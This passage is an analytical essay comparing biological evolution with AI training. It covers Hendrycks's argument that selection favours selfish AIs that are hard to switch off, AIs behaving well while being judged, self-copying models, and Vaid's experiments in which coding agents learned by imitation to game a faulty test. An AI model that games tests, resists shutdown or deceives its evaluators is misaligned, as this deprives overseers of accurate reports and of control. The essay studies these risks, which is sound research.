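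In sexual species a population also supplies mates, and competition for them explains much of the fighting among males. Sex also brings recombination, which reshuffles the genes of two parents. Each gene is combined with different genes in every generation, so it usually lasts only if it is useful in many different bodies. Meiotic drive is an exception. Meiosis, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, normally gives each of an animal's two copies of a gene an even chance of getting into any one egg or sperm, but some genes get into more than half. In mice, a group of genes called the t haplotype does this with a kind of poison that harms only the sperm lacking the haplotype.

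Suppose a driving gene reaches 90% of its carriers' offspring but makes carriers a fifth less fertile. An animal without the gene has 100 offspring and passes any one copy of a gene to 50 of them. A carrier has only 80 offspring, but 72 of them inherit the driving gene. The gene therefore spreads while it is rare, even though it makes its carriers less fertile.

The weights of a neural network do not replicate, so they cannot spread at the expense of the network as some genes do at the expense of the organism. Each weight is a number in a fixed position. Training can raise or lower it but cannot copy it or move it into another weight's position, and no stage like meiosis makes two weights compete for one place. Part of a network might still resist change if every small adjustment to it raised the loss. But that part would not multiply, so selection among copies could not refine its resistance.

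### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, makes an argument that survives all of this, because his population is not inside a training run. It consists of all the AI systems that companies, armies and individuals build and use. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. There will be many AIs, and they will differ, because users need different things from them.
2. New AIs will resemble earlier ones, because developers copy, adjust and imitate what already exists. This counts as retention even though no AI gives birth to another.
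3. Some AIs will spread more than others, because more people adopt or copy them.
4. AIs therefore meet Lewontin's conditions and will evolve by natural selection. The only open question is how strong the selection will be, which depends on how fast AIs change, how many there are and how fiercely their makers compete.
5. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, and the conditions under which it favours altruism will not hold between AIs and humans.
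6. The most influential AIs will therefore tend to be selfish.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to describe behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends to. He imagines one company that tells its AI never to break the law and another that tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options and will generally do better, so other companies will copy it. Similarly, an AI that is easy to switch off is less likely to last than one so entangled in daily operations that switching it off would be a nuisance.

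For step 5, he considers the usual sources of cooperation. Reciprocity protects humans only while they have something to offer in return, just as people do not trade favours with ravens. Kin selection would make AIs favour one another, since they have far more in common with each other than with humans. Selection between groups can favour groups whose members cooperate, but once humans no longer contributed anything, it would favour groups made up only of AIs.

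Steps 1 to 4 are hard to deny, but they establish little. Hendrycks lists legal systems, musical genres and car designs as things that meet the same conditions, and none of these has a drive for power. His definition of selfishness is very broad. It covers an AI that takes over a task and leaves people jobless, even if the AI has no idea what a human is. He grants in an appendix that selfishness in this sense does not entail seeking power or preserving oneself, since an agent can sometimes spread its information better by giving up resources or sacrificing itself. Predicting a particular trait requires knowing why some AIs spread more than others, and his examples of the law-breaking AI and the entangled AI are more informative about that than Lewontin's conditions.

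### Domesticated and feral populations

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they argue that a population can meet them and still be only marginally Darwinian. They use Godfrey-Smith's 2009 framework, which places populations along several dimensions, such as how accurately individuals replicate, how smooth the fitness landscape is, and how far success depends on an individual's own characteristics rather than luck. Bacteria in a flask are close to the clear-cut Darwinian cases. Most computer viruses are marginal because they replicate without any source of variation.

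AI development differs from clear-cut cases of natural selection in three ways. AI companies borrow ideas from any competitor, so lines of descent become more tangled than in animals, which inherit mainly from their parents. Engineers can also redesign a system from scratch, whereas evolution mostly proceeds through small changes. The third difference, which Boudry and Friederich emphasize most, is that people with some foresight decide which systems to develop, release and withdraw.

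Boudry and Friederich compare AI development with domestication, which biologists usually define by who controls reproduction. Breeders have produced many kinds of meek, obedient dogs, partly by killing aggressive animals or keeping them from breeding. Lewontin's conditions hold throughout, yet the resulting dogs are the opposite of selfish in the ordinary sense. Cocker spaniels have floppy ears because people like them, and saying that the spaniels' genes are selfishly manipulating people adds nothing to that explanation. Boudry and Friederich say Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection, using the minimal one to show that it applies to AI and the blind, unguided one to conclude that it produces selfishness. They add that domesticated AIs could still be dangerous, since an army could breed them to kill just as people have bred dogs to fight.

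Hendrycks anticipated part of this. He ignores the difference between natural and artificial selection because developers under competitive pressure choose whatever keeps them competitive, whether or not they like it. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation became safer under fierce competition because passengers, regulators and courts punished airlines for accidents. Their example is evidence against any general claim that competition makes products dangerous. It is less reassuring about faults that customers cannot see, or faults they enjoy, such as flattery.

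Selection by people is also less reliable when the AIs being selected understand the process. A capable AI that already wanted to survive might behave well while people were choosing. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. They are right that selection would not have created the trait in that case. But if training produced a little selfishness for another reason, people who judged only by behaviour would fail to remove it.

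In an earlier paper, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned about AI that can evolve. They distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) argues that even breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, which limits how well they can test for rare catastrophic failures. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* accepts the premise but notes that dog breeders also worked for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. That is true, but a breeder who misjudged a dog risked only being bitten. Breeding thousands of docile dogs shows how the next one will probably behave in ordinary conditions, but it is a poor test for a failure that happens once in a million cases and affects everyone.

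The two sides agree about what would happen without human control. Boudry and Friederich say that if AIs "went feral", copying themselves unsupervised and competing for computing power and money over many generations, they could well come to seek dominance and resist being switched off. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Müller and colleagues say AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, which they regard as a possible first step.

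Evolution requires variation as well as copying. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, notes that a model that copies its own file makes exact duplicates, which give selection no differences to act on. He also built very small language models, confined to a sandbox, that did vary. Each passed on a text that governed its offspring's training, and sometimes introduced errors into it. One harmless misspelling reached all 20 offspring of the model that had acquired it, and selection improved such lineages. Hintze judges that replication by teaching offspring is infeasible for large models for now. If several different models copied themselves exactly, some selection would still occur, because the fastest would become the most common. But this would only change how common the existing types were and could not build up a new drive step by step. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable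 AI needs operational risk thresholds*, therefore want regulators to assess how capable of evolving an AI deployment has become, as well as how capable the model is.

### Dogs as a model of training

In 2026 the comparison with breeding also entered the debate about training. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that optimization misses its target, citing people's willingness to use contraception even though evolution selected them for passing on genes. The breeding comparison suggests dogs as a different test case. Breeders selected dogs for how they behave around people, so they are judged by that behavior rather than by the dogs' inclusive genetic fitness. By that standard they did quite well, since many breeds hardly ever attack anyone unprovoked. AI developers likewise choose the text, tasks and rewards used in training, whereas nobody chose the selection pressures on early humans.

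This is a fair correction to premise 1 of the argument about missed goals, because it compares the product with what someone was actually selecting for. But it does not show that the two would still match in new conditions. Breeders observed dogs in homes and fields, never dogs with power over people. A vastly more intelligent dog might love being owned and still prefer better owners than humans. We can't rule that out from dogs' good behaviour around people, just as we can't tell from a squirrel hiding nuts whether it is planning for its descendants.

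Comparing training to selective breeding is misleading in two ways. First, gradient descent doesn't have to wait for a useful variant to be born, as a breeder does. Second, a breeder works with a population of animals that have rivals, mates and kin. Dog breeding also started from wolves that already had the drives of a social predator, whereas a network starts from random numbers. A language model's closest equivalent to that ancestry is pretraining on human writing, which gives post-training a stock of human behaviour to select from.

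### Where AI development brings back a population

Describing AI training as a single lineage is a simplification. Developers do several things that involve more than one candidate:

| Practice | What varies | What carries over | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter search | Settings of a run, such as the learning rate | Usually the best settings | Developers' tests |
| Choice among checkpoints | Saved states of a single run | One full set of parameters | Developers' tests |
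| A/B test | Versions that different users receive | The version that did better | Users' behaviour, by a measure the developers picked |
| Training on earlier models' outputs | Texts that models wrote | Behaviour, through the data | Whoever collects and filters the data |
| Self-play | The opponent, which changes as the network does | The network's own parameters | The score of the game |
| Many copies of an agent | Only what each copy has in its input | Nothing, unless someone trains on it | Nothing |

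When a developer picks one of N candidate models in a single round, the choice makes a trait at most N times as likely as it was in one candidate, because the winner can have the trait only if at least one candidate has it. A disposition that appears in one run in a million will appear in the winner of a 20-run search at most 20 times in a million. But the effect can be large for a common trait. If one run in ten produces a flatterer, and flatterers always win, the winner of 20 runs will be a flatterer 88% of the time. Choosing among runs or checkpoints can therefore amplify traits that gradient descent already produces fairly often, but it can hardly create a complex new drive.

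Repeated rounds are more powerful than a single one: if each winner becomes the starting point for the next 20 candidates, ten rounds could in principle raise the limit to 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion. Developers run such cycles on prompts and whole models. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, counts these cycles as domesticated evolution, because humans set the benchmarks and decide what gets copied. The premise of a single lineage is false in these cases, and what the process favours depends on the benchmark.

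A/B tests come closer to a struggle between rivals, since companies keep the version that users spend more time on and discard the other. Karpathy blames these tests for chatbots' tendency to seek approval. The versions never interact, so neither can gain by harming the other, and the test favours charm over aggression. Charm could lead to a kind of self-preservation. Hendrycks expects people to grow attached to likeable AIs and to protest at plans to destroy them. If companies then keep those versions running longer, traits that cause attachment will persist for the same reason that survival traits persist in animals, even if no AI wants to survive.

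Training new models on the outputs of old ones creates real heredity, though only partial, because a student model picks up only some of what its teacher knows. When developers choose the texts, this resembles breeding. When they instead gather text from the internet with little filtering, a model whose writing spreads widely has more influence on later models, even though nobody chose it for that role. Among current practices, this is probably the closest to one AI leaving more descendants than another. It would favour writing that people and programs tend to copy, which a model could produce without a drive for dominance.

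Self-play is the strongest evidence that a single lineage can acquire the traits of a competitive population. In the earlier hawk–dove game, a network that fights with probability p can be trained against a frozen copy of itself that fights with probability q. The network's own payoff is p(2 − 4q) + (1 − p)(1 − q), so its slope in p is 1 − 3q. The developer keeps updating the copy so that q follows p. The slope is then positive while p is below one third and negative above it, so training settles at one third, as natural selection did. Fighting returns without any birth or death because the reward now counts only one side's payoff, whereas the reward in the version that ended in peace counted both.

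Copies of one agent may not cooperate as close kin do, even though their relatedness is 1 and Hamilton's rule would favour helping whenever b exceeds c. A gene for helping spreads automatically when the relative it helped has offspring. But when one copy of an agent helps another during training, the shared parameters learn to help only if the reward for the first copy's action depends on what happened to the second. Identical copies may also behave alike without caring about each other.

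*Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, separates agents that adapt to one another, as in self-play, from agents that only interact or exchange information. Most deployed teams of agents are in the second group because their parameters stay fixed while they work, though behaviour can still spread among them.

### Cheating that spread without heredity

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the tests. An agent could honestly fail the faulty test or report it, or it could cheat by making its code return the wrong answer needed to pass. Most experiments used a single OpenAI model.

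Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Among agents who saw a record of teammates' work that included a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. Vaid also arranged agents in networks of 256, where each saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Where honest agents gave no warnings, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

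The cheat spread because the agents imitated what they saw, although a graph of these figures would look like a favourable gene spreading through a population. No agent had more successors than another, and nobody changed any model's parameters. The covariance term in the Price equation is therefore zero, and all of the change comes from the second term, which covers changes in the individuals themselves. One could treat the cheat as the thing that reproduces and the agents as its hosts, in which case the cheat would undergo a sort of selection. This would explain which tricks spread, but not why any agent would want to dominate the others.

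The experiments also measured how long the habit lasted. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat then got a new problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. The cheating depended mostly on the text that the agents could see.

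Hendrycks counts imitation as one way for AIs to meet the retention condition. Vaid's results support him on how fast imitation can spread a harmful behaviour, but they show weak retention from one task to the next. Training also affects which models imitate. Claude Opus 5.5, the one Anthropic model in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The behaviour would become heritable if a developer trained a later model on records full of accepted cheats, because it would then be in the parameters and every copy would start with it. Vaid leaves open whether this would cause lasting misalignment.

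### Which traits the difference blocks

When a developer trains one model on fixed text, or on problems with fixed answers, the usual biological explanations of dominance, status-seeking and sexual rivalry do not apply to it. Nor do those of altruism towards kin and an inborn tendency to return favours. We therefore lose a reason to expect the traits we might fear in a model, and also a reason to expect some we would hope for. Conflict between genes has no counterpart either, even when there are rival models, because weights do not replicate.

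This difference removes only some of the reasons to expect self-preservation in AI models. Companies delete models, so selection among released versions could favour traits that make a model hard to withdraw. Hinton's argument about subgoals also does not rely on selection.

The difference does not affect the argument about missed goals, which does not require a population. It also does not affect predictions about flattery or about anything a model picks up from human writing. For models that developers train against one another, the number of lineages predicts traits poorly. In the hawk–dove game, a single network can learn to fight or to keep the peace, depending on whose losses its reward includes.

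## Selecting learning algorithms versus adjusting the trained network directly

Natural selection favours genomes that build brains for which eating is rewarding, and each brain then learns for itself what to eat. Gradient descent adjusts the network directly. Some critics of trait transfer think this difference undermines two predictions that others draw from human evolution: that trained systems will have goals their makers did not intend, and that their abilities will jump suddenly.

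### Two levels against one

Gradient descent changes a network's parameters directly. The nearest thing to those parameters in an animal is the set of connection strengths in its adult brain, which depend on its genome and on what it learned in the environment it grew up in. Natural selection favours genomes whose adults leave more offspring, so it can influence connection strengths only by changing the genome. That influence is loose, partly because the genome is too small to specify every connection strength, a limit called the genomic bottleneck.

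A young bird might spend its first summer learning which bushes near the nest have sweet berries. If this helps it raise more chicks, selection can favour the genes that made it a good learner, such as genes for a better memory or a stronger liking for sweetness. But its knowledge of the bushes dies with it, and its chicks have to learn it again unless it teaches them. A network that learned the same thing in training would keep it in its weights.

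### Byrnes's alternative to the evolution analogy

In 2021 Byrnes used this structure to argue against a particular forecast about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason about as broadly as people can. The forecast was that an automated search would find AGI much as evolution found the human brain. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he defined the analogy by three ingredients:

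- **Outer and inner algorithms.** People run an outer algorithm, such as gradient descent, which searches automatically for an inner one.
- **The outer algorithm as lead designer.** The search does the real design work. The inner algorithm might plan ahead or do its own reinforcement learning without the programmers having any idea that it does.
- **The inner algorithm as the AGI.** The inner algorithm can think without help from the outer one. Humans meet this condition, since a person with a hard question does not have to wait for a few generations of descendants to answer it.

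Byrnes thought that AGI might well have two of these ingredients but not all three. One reason was the history of engineering, where people built flying machines by studying birds and aerodynamics rather than by breeding generations of machines. The other was that automated search suits programs that take little computation to run and are too complicated to write by hand, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can occupy a supercomputer for weeks but rest on a few simple principles. People had designed all the well-known ones by hand.

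He proposed a different mapping:

| In humans | In AI |
|---|---|
| The genome | The code for training and running the model |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained model |

In this comparison, engineers take the place of evolution. The genome also sets a brain's innate rewards, such as pleasure in sweetness or pain from injury, much as developers write an AI's reward function. Byrnes expected developers to copy at most the brain's learning algorithm and to choose their own rewards. On this mapping, an AI would have a primate's compassion or craving for status only if something in the reward or data encouraged it.

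Language models fit this description only in part. People wrote the learning algorithm that trains them, but training also gives them an ability nobody designed, in-context learning, which lets them adapt to their input without changing their parameters. They also answer questions without further gradient descent. A language model that qualified as AGI would therefore come close to having all three of Byrnes's ingredients. He considered GPT-3, then the leading language model, but set it aside because he did not think its kind of learning would be enough for AGI. His case therefore depends on how much a model can learn while its parameters stay fixed.

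### Pope's account of the human leap

The "sharp left turn" is Nate Soares's name for a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields while its good behaviour does not. People who expect it often cite human history. Human brains have changed little in the last 100,000 years, yet humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons, an advance far faster than any evolution had produced. By analogy, some process inside a trained network might improve the AI's abilities much faster than gradient descent does.

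Pope replied in 2023 that the human leap had a cause which AI training lacks. His argument has six steps:

1. In most species, what an animal learns dies with it, so only genetic changes build up over the generations.
2. Brains learn far faster than genomes change. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection takes one step.
3. Human culture passes some of this learning on. If only one part in 10,000 survives, that is still the equivalent of 120,000 updates per generation, so culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes.
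4. Humans therefore leapt ahead because culture began to save learning that had been going to waste. Individual brains did not suddenly become much better learners.
5. AI developers do not waste learning on this scale. They don't run billions of steps of training, make one small change to the training method and delete the model.
6. Human evolution therefore gives no reason to expect a sharp left turn in AI.

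The figure of one in 10,000 is a guess, but the argument does not depend much on it. If one part in a million survived, culture would still be 1,200 times as fast. The argument is weaker in treating one brain update and one generation of selection as equal amounts of progress. One brain update might record where somebody left a spear, whereas a generation of selection acts on many genes across a whole population. Pope thinks a brain update is probably worth more, but he has no measurement of either.

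Step 5 has better support. OpenAI reported that extensive tuning of GPT-4 at full size was not feasible, and that it predicted some aspects of the model's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. Pope doubts that all the tuning together used as much computation as the final run. He also cites Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, which trains a network to adapt quickly to new tasks. It used 10 to 40 times as much computation on its inner loop as on its outer loop. Other researchers later got about the same performance with almost none of the inner loop.

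Developers throw away learning when they train each new model from scratch, but Pope argues that saving it would gain little because each leading model uses so much more computation than the last. If each model uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on, or one ninth, of what the newest one used. Recovering all of it would be equivalent to about 11% more computation, compared with a 100,000-fold gain from culture.

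Pope allows that progress could be very rapid if AIs sped up AI research or sought out new training data that made them more capable. He grants that both would be somewhat like culture, since the output of one generation would improve the training of the next, but he expects smaller jumps because neither would recover as much previously wasted learning as human culture did. He also says that to repeat the human case, a developer would have to give an inner process about a billion times the optimization power of the outer one and then leave it unsupervised. However, an inner process could outpace the outer one and be hard to control with a much smaller advantage than an exact repeat of human history would require.

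### Ancestral and modern humans as two training runs

Pope also applies the two-level structure to goals. Modern humans have nearly the same g as their ancestors but a different e, so L(g, savannah) and L(g, city) are different brains, which Pope calls two training runs. The same training code can likewise be expected to produce different models from different data. For example, people who love ice cream have eaten it and found it rewarding, which their ancestors never had a chance to do. The usual argument about missed goals instead treats the ancient savannah as training and modern life as deployment. But a deployed network keeps the θ it learned in training and receives new inputs, whereas no living person learned anything on the savannah.

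He is right about learned tastes like this one. His point applies less well to the innate liking for sweetness, which selection set in the old environment and which still operates in the new one. That liking is a reward, though, rather than a finished pattern of behaviour. The equivalent mistake in AI would be to keep an old reward function for new tasks it does not suit.

The two-run argument also does not explain why people fail to value inclusive genetic fitness for its own sake, because their ancestors did not value it either. Pope attributes this to the two levels, since the brain's own learning signals include things like food and pain but not fitness. Selection could not fix this directly because it needs variation, and no ancestral human had the concept of genetic fitness, so people could not vary in how much they cared about it. Language models are trained on a great deal of text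 about what people want from AI, so training could attach their behaviour to the right concept, though it may not.

Human learning also has a mismatch. If lifetime learning corresponds to training, the brain's reward corresponds to the training target, and people do not simply pursue reward. Byrnes says he does not want to take cocaine, although it would set off his brain's reward system. People become attached to things that were rewarding in their own lives, such as friends or a family dog, and may refuse a pleasure that would make them lose those things. This is more encouraging than the contraception example, because the goals are understandably connected to the experience that produced them. But the outcome depends on the details of the reward and the data, which developers change with each new model.

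Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution differs too much from AI training for us to draw detailed lessons from it, and he restates the worry about goals without relying on evolution. He imagines Ev, a demigod who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. Ev gives them a learning algorithm and sensible innate drives, including one for sweet food, and tests the design in the Africa of the time, where it works well. Ev then leaves and returns in 2025 to find ice cream, video games, hormonal contraception and drugs that suppress hunger.

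In this story, Ev stands for AI programmers and each human lifetime stands for a training run. Ev chose every drive deliberately and still did not foresee the results, mainly because humans kept inventing things that changed their environment. Pope's point about two training runs does not refute this, because in Byrnes's story the learners themselves produce the new data. But the story depends on Ev staying away for 100,000 years. Byrnes concedes that developers can test their systems in isolation, study their internal workings and supervise them as they run, and he regards live supervision as an especially important difference. But he doubts that people could keep up with an AI that kept making discoveries by itself.

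### Disputes over how culture took off

Biology gives some reason to question Pope's first step. Kulveit (2023), in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, points out that animals pass things on in many ways besides genes. Parents teach, offspring imitate, mothers affect their young through hormones, and beavers leave dams behind. Kulveit also mentions mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another monkey perform it. They make up about 10% of the neurons in two regions of the monkey cortex, which he takes as a sign that monkeys could learn a lot by imitation. If animals could already pass on what they learned, and doing so was as valuable as Pope says, it is strange that evolution left so much of the benefit unused.

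The mirror neurons are weak evidence, because a monkey could have neurons that respond to a gesture and still be unable to learn a long procedure by watching. A commenter on Kulveit's post makes a similar objection to the whole list, arguing that none of these channels can carry much general knowledge without symbolic language, and that technology can build up only if each generation passes on more knowledge than is lost through death. Kulveit replies that language is exactly the kind of invention that could cause a sudden change.

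He suggests that culture was a second evolutionary process, in which ideas spread, varied and competed across many brains. This process led to trade, symbolic communication and the use of fire much faster than genetic evolution could have. As an illustration, he imagines that anyone who recites a particular string of 128 bits gains a 50% advantage in fitness. Our ancestors could have had more than enough capacity to pass on the string and still have waited a very long time for somebody to discover it. Human children now absorb far more than young chimpanzees, but genes have had about 10,000 generations to adapt to culture, so this capacity could be a result of culture rather than its cause.

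If the human leap came from passing on more learning, language models have already had most of the benefit, because they start with a huge written record. If it came from a new search among ideas, AIs could still make a similar leap once they began to build up ideas of their own. Kulveit does not show that this will happen, but he does show that Pope's conclusion needs more certainty about human prehistory than anyone has. Both accounts allow that individual brains improved gradually, so neither is evidence that one training run will suddenly produce a far better learner.

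Byrnes makes a related criticism in his 2025 essay. He divides progress into generating and passing on ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on them. In his reading, Pope explains only how ideas are passed on. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, with no new data, because they can judge which ideas make sense. Byrnes wrote in January 2025 that public AI models at the time did not select ideas in a way that built up permanently, and he expected a major transition when a future system did.

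### Training as evolution, context as a lifetime

A rival mapping still compares gradient descent to evolution. In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Karpathy that gradient descent produces a model that can learn in context, much as evolution produced brains that can learn within a lifetime. For example, a model working through a long problem can detect a mistake and try another approach without any change to its parameters.

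Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution" in his post *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025). A zebra can run within minutes of birth, so evolution must have built a great deal into the animal before it had any experience. Developers cannot rerun evolution, but they can avoid starting reinforcement learning from nothing by first training a network to imitate internet documents. The remark is about pretraining's role, not how it works.

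Patel objected that evolution gives animals a way of finding knowledge, whereas pretraining gives a model the knowledge itself. Karpathy answered that during pretraining a model picks up facts and also develops internal procedures for learning and solving problems. He would like to strip out much of the knowledge and keep the procedures, which would make the result more like what evolution passes on.

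Patel also said that Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words), which leaves room in the parameters for roughly 0.07 bits per token. While reading an input, the model stores about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results for each token, or 35 million times as much. Karpathy compared the parameters to a hazy memory of something read a year ago and the stored results to working memory.

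The ratio exaggerates how much more a model learns in context. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so one token can carry at most 17 bits of new information. Most of the 320 kilobytes must be the model's existing knowledge, applied to that token. The figures show that in-context learning and training store information very differently, but it is less clear that they work differently. Karpathy mentioned research in which networks that learned to fit straight lines to examples in their input seemed to do something like gradient descent internally.

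The rival mapping also fits poorly after the inner process ends. Selection cannot encode what an animal saw in its offspring's genome, whereas developers can train a model on the full text of its earlier reasoning. In training, the outer process can therefore use the content of the inner process as well as its result.

### How much a deployed model learns

By 2026 many AI systems reasoned at length before answering and kept notes from one task to the next. Commenters on Pope's essay have asked whether long reasoning recreates the inner process that he said no sensible developer would build. One of them replied that training can act on the content of the reasoning, and that the model keeps its representations of human values when a piece of reasoning ends, whereas an animal's offspring have to start over.

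The scale also differs. A model that writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning before receiving its reward takes 50,000 inner steps, about 24,000 times fewer than Pope's 1.2 billion. To detect an inner process like evolution's, Pope advises looking for a part of the system that updates its parameters about a billion times as often as the outer process does, but a language model doesn't update its parameters during reasoning.

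The same is true after release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual cycle as training, freezing, evaluating and deploying a model, with nothing from users' conversations entering the weights. Without a memory system, a model forgets a conversation when it ends, which *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares to the amnesia of people who cannot form new memories. One reason developers do not keep training a deployed model is catastrophic interference, in which training a network on a new task can badly damage its performance on old ones. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* traces this problem back to early research on neural networks.

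Agents work around this by writing notes for later sessions, or by summarizing their work when the context fills up. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that such methods will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 as models get better at using them. Not all models used them well when the paper was written. When given an irrelevant note about apples, Claude ignored it, but Kimi K2.5 always brought it up.

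Whether notes can replace changes to the weights is the subject of a dispute that began in March 2026. Byrnes (2026), in the discussion of *You can’t imitation learn how to continual learn*, proposes an experiment. Train a model on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then put linear algebra textbooks in its input and ask it to develop the subject further. Byrnes predicts that it would fail, for these reasons:

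1. A model processes its input through a fixed number of layers each time it writes a token.
2. Some concepts depend on others. To understand eigenvectors, a reader must first understand matrices and matrix multiplication.
3. The model's weights do not change, so it has to work its way up through all these concepts again for every token.
4. Its own notes do not help, because they are only more textbook for it to read in the same way.

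By contrast, studying changes the connections in a human student's brain, and after a few weeks she understands the same page at once.

A commenter disputes the fourth step, arguing that the model could work out an idea slowly, write an explanation suited to the way it reads, and then grasp the idea from that explanation in its early layers. Reinforcement learning could train it to write such explanations. The number of sequential steps allows for this, since a model with 100 layers that writes 50,000 tokens passes through 5 million layers in sequence. But a result from the top layer can reach the bottom layer only through the tokens the model writes, which carry only limited information. Nobody in the discussion had run the experiment, so how much the model can pass on through those tokens remains in dispute.

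Some methods move learning from the context into the weights. Another commenter points to Doc-to-LoRA, which the company Sakana published in February 2026. It trains a second network to read a document and immediately produce a small set of extra weights for the language model, which then no longer needs the document in its input. Byrnes does not count this as real continual learning, by which he means learning that can keep building new understanding indefinitely.

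Industry predictions have been more optimistic. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said there was evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas expected a satisfying solution in 2026. In July 2026, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues wrote in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field still largely treated continual learning as a problem of managing context, an approach they consider incomplete.

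Current agents therefore have an inner learning process, and it can matter a great deal within a task. The part that lasts beyond the task is mostly text, so it is more like culture than like the learning in a brain. This text can also act as a weak form of inheritance, as it did for the habit of cheating in Vaid's experiments.

If developers let deployed models keep changing their own weights, the models would become more like people who keep learning all their lives. This would weaken one objection to Byrnes's mapping. To reproduce evolution's two levels, however, developers would also have to run many such learners, choose among their learning rules by the results, and discard what each one had learned.

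### A taste for sugar under each mapping

The liking for sugar has an innate part, which makes sweetness rewarding, and a learned part, which is what a person comes to want after tasting particular foods. Flattery is a reasonable counterpart in a language model, since approval from users is usually a sign of a good answer but not always. Each mapping puts the two parts in different places:

| Mapping | Counterpart of the innate liking for sweetness | Counterpart of the learned love of ice cream |
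|---|---|---|
| Evolution is training, and a human is the trained model | A habit of agreeing with users, which training left in the weights because it raised the score | None. The habit simply responds more strongly to a new kind of user, such as one who wants support for a delusion |
| The genome is the training code, and a lifetime is training | A reward for answers that users like | Flattery that the model learns in training because it earns this reward |
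| Evolution is training, and a lifetime is in-context learning | A tendency in the weights to treat approval as a sign of success | A way of pleasing one particular user, which the model works out during a long conversation |

Pope criticizes the usual argument for the gap in the first row. The argument treats a taste that people acquire by eating as if they had always had it.

The mappings also lead to different predictions. On the first mapping, a model with fixed weights should flatter as soon as it interacts with the right kind of user. On Byrnes's mapping, flattery should appear during training and grow as the model finds easier ways to earn the reward. On the rival mapping, it should build up within a conversation and be gone at the start of the next, unless the model has saved notes. One system could do all three, so finding that a chatbot flatters people does not show which mapping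 is right. Comparing its behaviour at different stages of training, and at the start and end of long conversations, would be more informative.

The mappings also differ in what developers could do about flattery. A reward is easier to inspect and change than a disposition spread across billions of weights, so the problem looks most manageable on Byrnes's mapping. In practice, the reward for a chatbot's answers often comes from a second network trained to predict people's ratings, and developers cannot tell just by inspecting that network which answers it will score highly. Even so, people's taste for sugar is a better guide to flattery on Byrnes's mapping than on the usual one. With both sugar and flattery, a fixed reward was a good sign of something else under the original conditions, and a learner found an easier way to obtain the reward. This similarity holds whether natural selection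 or a programmer chose the reward.

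## The genomic bottleneck

Animals inherit a liking for sweetness but not a finished brain, because a genome is too small to store one. The human genome has about 3.1 billion bases. Each base is one of four chemical letters, so it can carry 2 bits, which gives the whole genome a capacity of 775 megabytes. A human brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons. Recording a single bit for each would take 12.5 terabytes, about 16,000 times the genome's capacity. A language model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 2 terabytes, about 2,600 times the genome's capacity.

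People have drawn opposite conclusions about AI from this difference. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans became honest and friendly partly because a small genome could not encode anything more cunning, so a large network need not turn out the same way. Others think no genome could make people want something as abstract as genetic fitness, so human indifference to fitness is poor evidence that AI systems will fail to adopt the goals they are trained to pursue.

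### Capacity and information learned

| Store | Bits | Compared with the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Human genome, 2 bits per base | 6.2 billion | 1 |
| 10¹⁴ synapses, 1 bit each | 100 trillion | 16,000 |
| 10¹⁴ synapses, 37 bits each | 3,700 trillion | 600,000 |
| A trillion parameters, 16 bits each | 16 trillion | 2,600 |
| A trillion parameters, 3.6 bits each | 3.6 trillion | 580 |

Recording where a synapse leads takes 37 bits (third row), enough to identify one neuron among 10¹¹.

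These figures are upper limits on what each store can hold. They do not measure how much information evolution or training put there. For example, a network takes up as much disk space before training, when its weights are random, as it does afterwards.

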